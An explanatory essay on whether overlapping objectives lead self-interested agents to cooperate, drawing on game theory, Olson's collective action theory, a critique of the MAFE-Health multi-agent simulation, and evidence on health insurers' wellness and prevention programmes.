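# Can Overlapping Interests Make Agents with Different Goals Cooperate?

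## What overlapping objectives are and when they change behaviour

People, firms and computer programs often act for someone else, as a hospital manager does for a board, an insurer for its owners, and a trading program for the bank that runs it. The aims of such parties usually differ, but their objectives overlap when some outcomes suit several of them. Political economists have asked since at least the 1960s, and computer scientists more recently, whether this overlap is enough to make self-interested parties cooperate. It sometimes is, but much depends on how much of the benefit goes to the party that produces it and on what each party expects the others to do.

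A health insurer's owners judge it by the difference between the premiums it collects and the claims it pays. Nobody pays it to keep people well, but it earns more when the people it covers are healthy because they make fewer claims, so its interest partly coincides with theirs. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated lending, health and education systems, concludes from a similar case that "overlapping indirect objectives can foster cooperative strategies" that do better than narrow, self-serving ones. But a shared gain changes what an agent does only under some conditions. An insurer that would save a little from a vaccination campaign, for example, may still prefer to let someone else pay for it.

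### Agents, stakeholders and stakes

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Its stakeholder, or principal, is the person or organisation whose interests it is meant to serve. The agent's direct objective is whatever the stakeholder explicitly rewards, such as an insurer's profit. An indirect objective is an outcome that earns the agent no reward itself but helps it achieve the direct objective. For example, a healthy population raises the insurer's profit. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a self-serving policy maximises the agent's own reward and ignores effects on anyone else. System well-being, or social welfare, is the total benefit to everyone affected, including people who make no decisions.

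Overlap and stake are also easy to confuse. Overlap is how far an outcome that is good for one agent is also good for the others or for the system. An agent's stake is the share of a benefit to the system that returns to the agent that paid for it. Suppose a programme to help people stop smoking costs an insurer 1 million and produces benefits worth 3 million. The insurer receives 0.6 million of this in lower claims, and the rest goes to the former smokers, their employers and other insurers. The overlap looks high because everybody gains from the outcome. But the insurer's stake is only one fifth, so it would lose 0.4 million if it paid for the programme alone.

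An agent can serve its principal faithfully and still not cooperate with anyone else. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls getting an agent to do what its principal wants a "vertical" problem, and reconciling several principals a "horizontal" one. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that aligning each AI agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

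In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result for one party depends on the choices of others. Games range from pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff raises everyone's, to pure conflict, where one agent's gain always comes with another's loss. Those in between are called mixed-motive games. Pant and Yu (2026) describe agents in these games as having partly overlapping and partly opposing objectives, and treat the balance between the two as a matter of degree. Their software, *Coopetition-Gym v1*, is a set of twenty test environments for learning agents. It keeps the payoffs of a situation separate from the rewards on which the agents train, so a researcher can change what the agents pursue without changing the payoffs.

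The middle of the range is very large. Dafoe and colleagues cite a taxonomy of games with two players and two actions each, which has 144 distinct games when each player ranks the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This is encouraging for cooperation, but if nearly every situation contains an overlap, its presence alone cannot explain why some agents cooperate and others do not.

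The usual way to predict what self-interested agents will do is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents, and one game may have several.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

The statement that cooperation outperforms self-serving behaviour can mean at least three things:

1. The total is higher. Add up the benefits to everyone affected, and the sum exceeds what self-serving policies would yield.
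2. There is mutual gain. Every agent is better off if all cooperate than if none does.
3. Each agent has a private reason to cooperate. It does better by cooperating whatever the others do.

The total can rise even when some of the agents lose heavily. If an insurer pays 6 for a benefit of 10 that goes entirely to other people, the total rises by 4 but the insurer is 6 worse off. Mutual gain rules out such losses, but it does not guarantee a higher total, because people outside the arrangement may lose more than the agents gain. For example, two firms that agree to raise their prices both profit at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues have a separate category, collusion, for cooperation that nobody outside the group wants.

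Only a private reason lets us predict what a self-interested agent will do without relying on promises, threats or guesses about the other agents. If each agent has a private reason to cooperate, and cooperating also benefits the others, then there is mutual gain. But there can be mutual gain without each agent having a private reason to cooperate, and most of the difficulty comes from such cases. A game is a social dilemma if it offers mutual gain but every agent has a reason to refuse to cooperate.

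Each meaning needs different evidence. Showing a higher total requires only comparing two sums, while showing mutual gain requires each agent's separate payoff. Showing a private reason requires testing whether a single agent profits by switching to a self-serving policy while the others keep cooperating, then repeating the test with the others refusing to cooperate. Counting cooperative acts does not establish any of these, since an agent that gives up 6 to create a benefit of 5 has cooperated but lowered the total by 1. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), which models an outside party that pays agents to cooperate, concludes that designers should aim at welfare rather than the frequency of cooperation or the cost of inducing it.

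### A game with a threshold

A small game shows how the three meanings differ. Two agents each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to give up 6 units to create a benefit of 10 units. An agent that does so keeps a share s of the benefit, called its stake, and the other agent gets the rest without having to do anything.

An agent that acts gains 10s and loses 6, so acting changes its own payoff by 10s − 6. If the other agent also acts, the first agent gains a further 10(1 − s), but it would gain this whether or not it acted itself, so this doesn't affect its decision. The table gives the payoffs at two values of s, with the first agent's payoff before the second's.

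| | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first agent acts | 1, 3 | −1, 5 |
| Neither acts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At s = 0.7, acting raises an agent's own payoff by 1, whatever the other does, so both act and each ends with 4. At s = 0.5, acting lowers it by 1, so both refuse and end with nothing, although each would have had 4 if both had acted. Cooperation fails at s = 0.5 because neither agent has a private reason to act, even though the higher total and the mutual gain from both acting are the same in the two columns.

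The agent's behaviour changes at s = 0.6, where 10s equals the cost of 6 and the agent is indifferent. Below that point, the size of the stake makes no difference to behaviour. Raising both agents' stakes from 0.1 to 0.5 would change nothing, but a further rise from 0.58 to 0.62 would take the total from 0 to 8. Cooperation therefore does not increase gradually with overlap, at least where an agent faces a single yes-or-no choice.

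An agent with stake s acts if s > c/b, where c is the project's cost and b is its benefit. This means the agent will pay for projects whose benefits are more than 1/s times their costs. Whether a stake is large enough therefore depends on the project's return. A stake of one tenth is enough for a project that returns twenty times its cost, but not for one that returns five times its cost. The insurer with a fifth of the benefit would refuse to fund the smoking programme, which returns three times its cost, but would fund a project that returned six times its cost.

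### When both must act

In the sharing game, an agent can ignore what the other will do. But in many joint projects, a contribution is wasted unless somebody matches it. Suppose the two agents can produce a benefit of 20, split equally, but only if each contributes 6. If both contribute, each receives 10, for a net gain of 4. An agent that contributes alone loses 6, and one that doesn't contribute gets 0 whatever the other does.

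Both acting is now a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that withdrew would give up 4. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, since an agent that acted alone would lose 6. This structure is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If an agent believes that the other will act with probability p, acting is worth 10p − 6 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. Two agents who are each 55 per cent confident that the other will act will therefore both refuse, even though both want the project and neither would gain by cheating.

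Talk may be enough to secure cooperation in the stag hunt, but the sharing game at s = 0.5 would need a larger stake or some form of enforcement. In the sharing game, a promise to act gives little assurance because each agent gains by breaking it. In the stag hunt, an agent that expects the other to keep its word wants to keep its own, and an agent that plans not to act gains nothing by persuading the other to act.

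Giving one agent a larger stake can even harm a joint project, because it reduces the other agent's stake and both have to be willing. If the 20 is split into 12 and 8, the agent with 12 needs only 0.5 confidence in its partner, but the agent with 8 now needs 0.75. If the split is 14 and 6, the agent with 6 would merely break even if it were certain of its partner, so it probably won't join.

Dafoe and colleagues discuss an asymmetric version of the stag hunt called the one-sided assurance game. One player does best by cooperating whatever the other does, while the second does best by cooperating only if the first does. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium and the best result for both. But the second player has to understand the first player's incentives well enough to rely on them. If it misjudges them, it may refuse a safe offer to cooperate.

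David Hume described something close to the stag hunt in 1739–40, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reproduces. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not manage it, partly because so complicated a plan would be hard to coordinate. If the work needs all thousand, then even if each keeps a promise to turn up 999 times in 1,000, the chance that the other 999 all appear is about 37 per cent, well short of the 60 per cent required with the numbers above. Hume's other reason was that each person would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. This is free riding, or enjoying a benefit that others have provided, and it belongs to the sharing game.

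Repetition makes the two games more alike. Suppose the agents play the sharing game repeatedly at s = 0.5, with probability d of another round after each one, and each agent acts until the other refuses, then refuses forever. An agent that keeps to this policy expects a total of 4/(1 − d). One that refuses in the first round gets 5 and then nothing, so keeping to the policy is at least as good when d is at least 0.2. At a stake of 0.3, the refuser gets 7 and d must be at least about 0.43. In repeated play, then, the stake does matter below 0.6, because a larger stake makes cooperation easier to sustain. But permanent refusal by both agents is also an equilibrium, so each agent's best choice still depends on what it expects the other to do.

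### Olson on groups

The economist Mancur Olson gave the threshold its classic form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that groups of people with a common interest will not necessarily act to further it, contrary to a common assumption of his time. He studied collective goods, which nobody in the group can be kept from enjoying once someone has provided them. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains from providing the good alone if F > C/V. With a cost of 6 and a value of 10, the threshold is again 0.6.

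Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member passes this test. Such a group will presumably get its good, and may need no organisation to do so. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but there are few enough members that each notices whether the others contribute. Such a group may get the good, but only with some coordination. In a large, "latent" group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and members contribute only if someone rewards them individually for doing so or punishes them for not doing so. Our two agents at s = 0.5 form an intermediate group. Olson leaves the outcome for such groups open largely because members might respond to each other, but our agents fail in a single round because they have no chance to do so.

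Even in a privileged group, the member with the largest fraction will buy more of the good only until its share of the next unit's value equals that unit's cost. If it receives half of the group's gain, it stops when spending 1 more would still bring the group 2. The other members already enjoy what it has bought, so they have no reason to add anything. Olson called the result a surprising tendency toward the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The same thing happens in the sharing game if one agent has a stake of 0.7 and the other 0.5. The first acts and ends with 1, while the second refuses and ends with 3. If both had acted, the total would have been 8 instead of 4.

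Agents that would each gain by paying for a shared good may also hold back in the hope that another will pay. Suppose a good costs 6 and is worth 7 to each of two agents, and only one needs to pay. Either would gain 1 by paying, but 7 if the other paid. Olson conceded in a footnote that every member of a privileged group might hold back because each was counting on the others, though he doubted that they would make this mistake permanently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a subgroup that could profitably supply the good also faces its own collective action problem, made worse by resentment of the many who contribute nothing.

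Olson's condition for getting the right amount of a collective good is that members share its additional costs in the same proportion as its additional benefits. If the agents in the sharing game at s = 0.5 split the cost of 6 for each act equally, each pays 3 and gains 5, and the dilemma disappears with the stakes unchanged. Olson illustrates the problem with a farm whose tenant supplies all the labour and fertiliser and hands over part of the crop. The tenant stops when the cost of more effort reaches the value of the tenant's part of the extra harvest, so the farm produces less than it should. If landlord and tenant split the cost of each input as they split the crop, the tenant no longer has a reason to stop early.

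### Rulers with a stake in their country

Nearly three decades later, Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, applied the same reasoning to warlords. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, who controlled part of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed the bandits who roamed it, and most of the people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no interest in what his victims produce next year, whereas a "stationary bandit" who takes a regular share of their income does better when they earn more. Olson called this stake in the society's output an "encompassing interest". The larger it is, the more reason the ruler has to pay for order, roads and other public goods.

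His numerical example is a ruler who collects one third of any increase in national income. The ruler spends on public goods until the last unit of spending raises national income by three units. A road that costs 1 and adds 4 to national income brings the ruler 1.33, so it gets built. A road that costs 1 and adds 2 brings the ruler only 0.67, so it doesn't get built, although the country would be better off by 1. Because the amount of spending can vary, the ruler's behaviour changes by degrees, and a larger share makes projects with lower returns worth funding. The public goods the ruler does supply may still be enormously valuable compared with anarchy.

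However, this ruler's only stake in the economy is the share he takes in tax. The self-interest that leads him to build roads also leads him to set taxes at the level that raises the most revenue, which is far more than the roads cost. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) compared such a ruler with a governing majority that is just as selfish but also earns income in the market. Heavy taxes reduce that income, which gives the majority a reason for restraint that the autocrat lacks. McGuire and Olson proved that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would take, and that one with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing and provides the ideal level of public goods. The source of an agent's stake can therefore affect its behaviour as much as the size of the stake does.

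The economist Thomas Wilke objected in *The Investment Theory of Wars* (2002) that this theory's stationary bandit reigns peacefully, which is hard to reconcile with the number of wars in human history. Olson had already written in 1993 that the costs of autocrats arise mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. Wilke's objection still shows a limit of the argument, because a ruler's encompassing interest covers his own territory and gives him no comparable reason to spare the people across the border.

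Another limit, which Olson stressed, is how long the ruler expects to stay in power. An autocrat who expects a short reign gains more by confiscating any asset that is worth more today than the taxes it would yield during that reign. For example, a ruler who is entitled to a third of everything the country produces but is likely to be gone in two years has good reason to seize a mill that would have yielded tax revenue for thirty years.

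## The simulated health system behind the claim

The claim that overlapping objectives foster cooperation comes from an experiment on MAFE-Health, a health system simulated by Lazri and colleagues. It consists of an insurer, a hospital and a government planner. The insurer pays for its customers' hospital care out of their premiums, which puts it in a similar position to Olson's ruler, who builds roads because he collects a share of what his subjects earn.

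The study is mainly about fairness, and its abstract doesn't mention overlapping objectives. Lazri and colleagues wanted their three simulations to give other researchers realistic settings in which to test whether algorithms treat groups of people fairly over time. They released the paper in February 2025 and revised it a year later, and it appears among the 2026 posters of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

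The claim is a comment on one result, which is that the choice of training objective mattered less in the health simulation than in the other two. The authors took this as a sign that profit and health went together there. They concluded that even when stakeholders' explicit priorities diverge, "overlapping indirect objectives can foster cooperative strategies that outperform narrow ...".

### People, premiums and hospital beds

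The simulated people are based on responses from 2014 to 2016 to the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey. The authors dropped everyone with a missing answer. Each simulated person has a real respondent's age, income, region, family size, smoking habits, and answers about how often they had recently felt nervous, sad or hopeless. A linear regression turns these characteristics into a health score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. The authors also resampled the population to widen the gaps between groups, so that fairness methods would have disparities to reduce. The population therefore isn't a representative sample of the country, although the individuals are realistic.

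Everyone starts out healthy, and a run of the simulation, called an episode, lasts for up to 100 time steps. In each step a healthy person may fall ill, and a person who is ill may recover, die or stay ill. People who die re-enter the population as replacements. The three agents observe different things and make different decisions:

| Agent | Observes | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Everyone's characteristics | A premium for each person, up to $1,000 | Every 6 steps |
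| Hospital | People waiting for a bed | Their order in the queue | Every step |
| Central planner | Everyone's characteristics | How to divide a public budget | Every 6 steps |

The insurer's only decision is what premium to charge each person. It sees the person's health information when it sets the premium, but it can't pay for a check-up or open a clinic. If its hospital bills ever exceed the premiums it has collected, the episode ends early.

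The planner has a budget of $250 million. It chooses how much to save and how much to spend on premium subsidies, public health and hospital building, then divides each kind of spending among four regions. Within a region, subsidies are inversely proportional to income per head, so someone with half a neighbour's income gets twice the subsidy. Each hospital building project costs $30 million plus $1 million per bed. Twenty beds cost $50 million in one project but $80 million in two, which gives the planner a reason to save up.

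### How people fall ill, recover and buy insurance

In each time step, a healthy person falls ill with probability

P(ill) = A × (1 − insured) + (B/5) × health score

where "insured" is 1 for someone with insurance and 0 for someone without, and A and B are constants. Suppose A is 0.1 and B is 0.2. A person with a health score of 3 then has a risk of 0.12 with insurance and 0.22 without it. The difference is A, and it is the same for everybody. Lazri and colleagues set both constants to 0.4, which makes insurance far more powerful, as the right-hand half of this table shows.

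| Health score | Insured (A = 0.1, B = 0.2) | Uninsured (A = 0.1, B = 0.2) | Insured (A = B = 0.4) | Uninsured (A = B = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 5 (worst) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With the authors' constants, the healthiest person without insurance is more likely to fall ill than the least healthy person with it. They included this effect because uninsured people have less access to early diagnosis and routine treatment. This is plausible, but they chose the size of the effect instead of estimating it from the survey. Buying insurance immediately cuts a person's risk by 40 percentage points, whatever care the person later receives. Selling insurance therefore improves health in MAFE-Health by construction, so the simulation can't be evidence that it does so anywhere else.

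Two further probabilities determine whether an illness kills someone. In each step the illness ends with probability P(end), and if it ends, the patient dies with probability P(fatal). The chance of dying in that step is P(end) × P(fatal), and the chance of recovering is P(end) × (1 − P(fatal)). For example, if P(end) is 0.5 and P(fatal) is 0.1, the patient has a 5 per cent chance of dying, a 45 per cent chance of recovering and a 50 per cent chance of staying ill. P(fatal) is meant to rise with the length of the illness, the wait for a bed and the patient's health score. The hospital therefore affects survival by moving patients up the queue, which shortens their wait. Insurance has no direct effect on either probability, but it can save lives by reducing the number of people who fall ill and need a bed.

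Public health spending works on the characteristics behind the health score. In each step, a person's changeable characteristics improve with probability

P(improve) = Q + R × σ(Vx + W)

where x is the amount that the planner spends in the person's region, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants. The characteristics stay the same with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise get worse. More spending means that more people improve, but each extra dollar eventually adds less.

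Every six steps, people decide whether to buy insurance at the premium on offer. Let p be the premium after any subsidy, and y the family's income divided by the number of people in it. The probability that a person buys is

P(buy) = 1 − e^(−y/p)

so the chance is 95 per cent when income per head is three times the premium, and 63 per cent when the two are equal. The paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would make every probability negative.

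The printed mathematics contains other slips. With the paper's constants, spending the whole budget on public health would raise P(improve) only from 0.683 to 0.690, so the planner would have almost no reason to spend anything on it. If W were −4 instead of 4, the range would be a more sensible 0.30 to 0.69. The formula for P(fatal) raises a negative constant to a power that need not be a whole number, and the result is generally not a real number. The software is open source, so researchers can check what it computes, but nobody could rebuild the simulation from the paper alone.

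Three experiments tested whether the planner's tools have an effect. One gave everyone insurance, another provided hospital beds, and the third allowed unlimited public health spending, with everything else unchanged. Mortality fell in all three. The public health result suggests that the program uses different constants for P(improve) from the printed ones.

### One score for three agents

The MAFE software lets a user give each agent its own objective, but in their experiments Lazri and colleagues gave all the agents in a simulation the same one. This shared objective is a weighted sum of rewards and fairness penalties, which they compute once, at the end of an episode.

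One of the rewards in MAFE-Health is the insurer's profit. The others are rates over the whole episode: the share of people with insurance, the share of healthy people who fall ill and the share of illnesses that end in death. The illness and death rates count negatively. The fairness penalties measure how much each rate varies between the four regions, using the standard deviation. If 90 per cent of people have insurance in three regions and 70 per cent in the fourth, the insurance penalty is about 0.087. It would be zero if all four regions had the same rate.

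To train the agents, the authors adapted an existing technique and called the result the Fair Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method, or F-MACEM. Each agent's policy is a small neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters. The method works as follows:

1. For every parameter of all the networks, keep an average value and a measure of spread.
2. Draw a complete set of parameters at random from around those averages. This gives one insurer, one hospital and one planner.
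3. Run the three together for a whole episode and record their joint score.
4. Repeat until 100 such teams have each had an episode, then pick the 20 with the highest scores.
5. Reset the averages and spreads to match those 20 teams, so that the next draws resemble them.
6. After 40 rounds, use the final averages as the agents' policies.

The method selects whole teams, regardless of how well each agent did for itself. Suppose one team's insurer charges low premiums, which reduces its profit by 5 but improves the rest of the score by 8. That team ranks higher, so later insurers will tend to charge less. An insurer that cared only about its own profit would have raised the premiums again. In the sharing game with a stake of 0.5, the agents failed because each gained by refusing to act. A method that ranked pairs by their combined payoff would easily have gotten both to act.

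Even agents with identical objectives may not find a good policy. On the loan simulation, F-MACEM did significantly better than versions of two standard methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, that learn from a reward at each time step. When the authors simplified the simulation so that each applicant's long history became a single event, all three methods learned steadily. They think the standard methods struggled with the full version because decisions take a long time to have an effect, and because a rate over a whole episode doesn't break down into separate rewards for each step.

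### Training on profit alone

In the experiment behind the claim, Lazri and colleagues trained agents on three versions of the objective. The first contained only profit, the second added the fairness penalties, and the full version also included the rates. They then measured how each set of agents did on profit, fairness and the rates, including any it had not trained on.

In the lending and education simulations, leaving something out of the objective usually made the agents worse at it. Loan agents that trained without the rates in their objective levelled off at a much lower score on them than agents that trained on the full objective. Education agents that trained only on the employer's profit at first got worse on rates such as admissions and graduation, but by the end had roughly returned to where they started. The differences were smaller in the health simulation. Agents that trained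 only on the insurer's profit came closer to the results of agents trained on the full objective for coverage, illness and death, although their reward included none of these.

The authors' explanation is that an insurer earns most when many people have insurance and few of them fall ill. The equations support this. At a given premium, an extra customer brings in money and also becomes less likely to fall ill. Public health spending lowers the insurer's bills by reducing the number of people who need a hospital. So even a planner that wanted only to enrich the insurer would have good reasons to subsidise premiums and prevent illness. Interests overlap less in the loan simulation, where approving another applicant raises the approval rate but can lose the bank money if the borrower defaults. In the education simulation, a higher salary is good for the worker but beyond a certain point reduces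 the employer's profit.

Profit and health probably don't coincide everywhere in MAFE-Health either. A new hospital bed lowers the risk that a patient will die, but it may also give the insurer another hospital stay to pay for. The insurer doesn't permanently lose a customer who dies, because people who die re-enter the population. Its profit may therefore be a good guide to how many people fall ill but not to how many of them survive. The authors' learning curves combine coverage, illness and death into one measure, so a gain in coverage could hide a loss in survival.

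Agents trained on different objectives could also produce similar results if their choices had little effect on health. The experiments with beds, universal insurance and unlimited public health spending count against this, since each changed mortality. But those were extreme interventions, and the agents had to choose among more moderate ones. If nearly everybody would buy insurance at any premium up to the cap, for example, coverage would be high whatever the agents were trained on. Comparing these agents with ones that acted at random, or that were trained to make the population sicker, would help separate the two explanations.

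Even if the authors' explanation is right, the result doesn't support the second half of their claim, that cooperative strategies outperform narrow ones. In the health simulation, agents with a narrow objective did nearly as well as agents with a broad one. This is evidence that the insurer's profit is a fairly good stand-in for health in MAFE-Health. The broad objective had a large advantage in the lending and education simulations, where the overlap was weaker.

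Another experiment by Lazri and colleagues adds some support for the idea of overlap. They varied the weight on fairness relative to the other rewards and found that fairness reduced those rewards only slightly, except when it was weighted much more heavily. Sometimes a fairness penalty even raised the other rewards, by steering training away from poor policies it would otherwise have settled on. But this happened across the three simulations, so it doesn't show that health insurance is special.

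### Who pays for the alignment

When the agents trained on the full objective, the insurer learned to set premiums close to the $1,000 cap. The planner put the largest share of its budget into public health and also spent heavily on subsidising premiums. According to Lazri and colleagues, these subsidies kept insurance affordable despite the high prices.

The high premiums follow from the equation for buying insurance. Leaving subsidies aside, the insurer's average takings from one person are p(1 − e^(−y/p)), where p is the premium and y is income per head. The slope of this expression is 1 − (1 + y/p)e^(−y/p), which is positive for every premium, so a higher premium always brings in more money. For a person with an income per head of $1,500, raising the premium from $500 to $1,000 lowers the chance of a sale from 95 to 78 per cent but increases average takings from $475 to $777. The insurer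 also pays hospital bills for fewer customers, so only the cap gives it a reason to stop raising the premium.

The higher price worsens health, however. Under the authors' constants, losing 17 percentage points of coverage raises the average risk of illness by about 7 percentage points in every time step. The insurer and the population both benefit when more people have insurance at a given price, but they have opposite interests in the price itself.

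The planner's subsidies cover this gap. If the planner gives the same person $500 towards a $1,000 premium, the person again pays $500 and the chance of a sale returns to 95 per cent, while the insurer receives the full $1,000. On average, the planner spends $475, the household pays $302 less than it would at a $1,000 premium without a subsidy, and the insurer takes in $173 more. But a $500 premium with no subsidy would have produced the same coverage at no public expense, and the insurer would have taken in an average of $475 instead of $950.

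The agents' objective favours the more expensive arrangement because it includes the insurer's profit but not what households pay in premiums or the public pays in subsidies. Moving $475 from the public budget to the insurer doesn't change the total benefit, but it adds $475 to the profit that the agents train on. The planner's budget is limited, so it has less money for other uses, but it isn't rewarded for spending less. If the objective also counted what households and taxpayers pay, premiums and subsidies would cancel out as transfers, and the agents would have no reason to push prices up to the cap.

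The insurer in MAFE-Health gains from a healthy population but charges it nearly as much as the rules allow, like Olson's autocrat, who builds roads but also taxes heavily. The overlap in interests may make the insurer want healthy customers, but it gives the insurer no reason to charge them less.

The premiums and spending that the authors describe come from the full objective, which rewarded coverage and health directly. They show how a team behaves when it is rewarded for health, so they can't explain why agents trained only on profit did almost as well. It would be useful to know whether the planner also subsidised premiums and invested in public health when it trained on profit alone.

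### No self-serving agents

The claim compares cooperative strategies with self-serving ones, but Lazri and colleagues didn't train any self-serving agents. When the objective was profit alone, the hospital and the planner pursued the insurer's profit too. A government planner that works only to raise an insurer's profit isn't serving itself, and its priorities don't diverge from the insurer's. The experiment compared three teams, and all the agents within each team had the same objective.

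To test the claim, the authors would need to give the agents different objectives. When they describe the software, they suggest that the insurer might minimise its costs, the hospital improve its patients' outcomes and the planner reduce inequality. Each agent would then have to improve its own policy from its own reward, which makes cooperation harder to reach than joint training does. Comparing these agents with a jointly trained team would show whether cooperation produces a higher total reward and whether every agent gains from it. Retraining one member of the team for its own benefit would show whether it had a private reason to cooperate.

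An experiment on the loan simulation comes closest to changing one agent at a time. Its three agents represent departments of one bank, which approve applications, pay out the loans and manage debts. The researchers first found the best fixed policy they could, which approved every applicant and gave slightly more debt relief to the disadvantaged group. Then they let one department learn while the other two kept to the fixed policy, and finally let all three learn together, which produced the best results. But a department that learned alone was still learning to raise the whole bank's score, so the experiment measured the value of letting more agents adapt and couldn't show whether any of them would have gained by working only for itself.

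The simulated health system also does not test whether the insurer's stake is large enough. Unlike the insurer that refused to fund the smoking programme, the insurer in MAFE-Health never has to decide whether to pay for prevention, because the planner pays for all public health work and hospital beds. The only sacrifice the insurer could make for the population's health is to charge less. It still charged close to the maximum after training on an objective that explicitly weighted coverage, illness and death.

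MAFE-Health is a favourable case in other ways. It has only one insurer, so people either buy from it or go without, and customers who have stayed healthy can't take the savings to a rival. The insurer also can't refuse claims, so it can reduce its hospital bills only if fewer customers fall ill or if it has fewer customers. A real insurer may find it cheaper to dispute a bill than to prevent an illness. The simulated insurer could in principle use its detailed health information to charge more to people who are likely to need a hospital, which would discourage them from buying. The authors report only average premiums, which can't show whether it did this, although premiums that are nearly all at the cap would leave it little room to do so.

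Lazri and colleagues chose the cooperative setting to demonstrate the software in one concrete scenario, and they note that users can adapt it to others. A shared objective also lets researchers measure the whole system's success with a single score. This is a reasonable choice for studying how fairly a system could treat people if its agents worked together, but it is less suitable for finding out whether they would choose to do so. The software already accepts a separate set of weights for each agent, so researchers could test this without building a new simulation.

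## Real health insurers and the return on prevention

The insurer in MAFE-Health never had to decide whether to pay for prevention, because the planner bought all of it. Real insurers face that decision, and a few spend heavily on keeping their members well. The best-known example is Discovery, a South African health insurer. Members of its Vitality programme earn points for going to the gym, buying healthy food and having health checks, and the points bring discounts on gym membership, flights and hotels. Vitality also operates in Britain, where it calls its business model "Shared Value Insurance". According to Vitality's *Delivering a truly preventative approach that helps people live longer*, members received over £99 million in rewards and discounts in one year.

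A member who exercises should make fewer claims, so the insurer can spend part of the saving on rewards and keep the rest. This works only if the rewards change members' habits enough to cut their medical bills, and if those members are still with the insurer when the bills fall.

### Do the rewards make members healthier?

The published figures look impressive. The actuary Emile Stipp analysed data on more than 900,000 members of the South African programme. Life Insurance International's *Increasingly wellness programmes* reports that fitter members who took part had 9.6 per cent fewer hospital admissions than inactive ones, and their stays were about half a day shorter. For the British programme, Stipp told the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2009) that hospital costs were 30 to 45 per cent lower, depending on how engaged members were. One reward is an Apple Watch that members receive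 upfront, with repayments that depend on how active they are. RAND's *Assessing the role of incentives in promoting physical activity* found that people with this incentive were more active and remained so over time.

All of these compare people who chose to take part with people who didn't. Suppose an insurer's fit members cost it 700 a year each and its unfit members 1,000, and it offers everyone a cheap gym membership. If only the people who already exercise accept, participants will cost 30 per cent less than everyone else although nobody's habits have changed. Stipp adjusted his figures for risk, but an adjustment can only remove differences that appear in the insurer's records. *Participation in Fitness-Related Activities of an Incentive-Based Health Promotion Program* tracked gym visits and hospital claims over several years among 304,054 adults in the South African plan. This is a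 better approach because it helps account for lasting differences between people, but it doesn't help with someone who stops going to the gym because they are falling ill.

Two American trials avoided the problem by choosing at random whom to offer a workplace wellness programme. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) describes one at the University of Illinois with nearly 5,000 employees. Participants already had lower medical spending than non-participants in the year before the programme began. After more than two years, the programme had increased the number of people having health screenings, but it had no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or how healthy employees said they were. The results were precise enough to rule out 84 per cent of the effects on medical spending and absence reported by earlier studies.

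*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports a trial at a retail company with about 33,000 employees, which introduced a wellness programme at 20 randomly chosen sites out of 160. After 18 months, employees at those sites were 8 percentage points more likely than employees at the other sites to say they exercised regularly. The two groups did not differ significantly in weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, medical spending or absences.

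Vitality offers different rewards to different people, so it may work better than these programmes did, but the Illinois trial found the kind of self-selection that would make Vitality's figures misleading. Exercise might also prevent illnesses that take a decade to appear, but savings that far off are of limited use to an insurer because members may leave before then.

### Prevention that pays quickly, and prevention that never does

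Insurers have a stronger financial reason to pay for prevention when a specific treatment soon averts an expensive event. For example, someone with asthma who takes the right medication may avoid an emergency admission a few months later. If the insurer spends 50 on getting members to take it and avoids 80 in hospital bills within the same policy year, it gains 30 even if every member leaves when the year ends.

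Insurers do spend some money on prevention voluntarily. *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision* (Li, 2023) studies the US health insurance exchanges, where people without cover from an employer or the government buy their own. Insurers there spend an average of $107 per member per year, only 1.7 per cent of premiums, on improving care, for example by reminding people that a cancer screening is due or paying doctors a bonus for each screening. Since customers hardly consider preventive care when they choose a plan, Li infers that insurers expect the spending to reduce what they pay out later. But use of eight common preventive services falls about 20 percentage points short of government targets on average, and Li estimates that insurers would have to spend three to four times as much to meet them.

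Some prevention is worth having but saves no money. Graves, in *Coverage Churn and Incentives for Prevention and Innovation*, gives the example of a service that costs $2,000 more than current care and adds 0.09 years of life in full health. If society values such a year at $25,000, the benefit is worth $2,250, so the service is worth buying. But it doesn't lower anyone's medical bills, so the insurer gains nothing unless the patient will pay a higher premium for it. Li found that customers would pay almost nothing for prevention.

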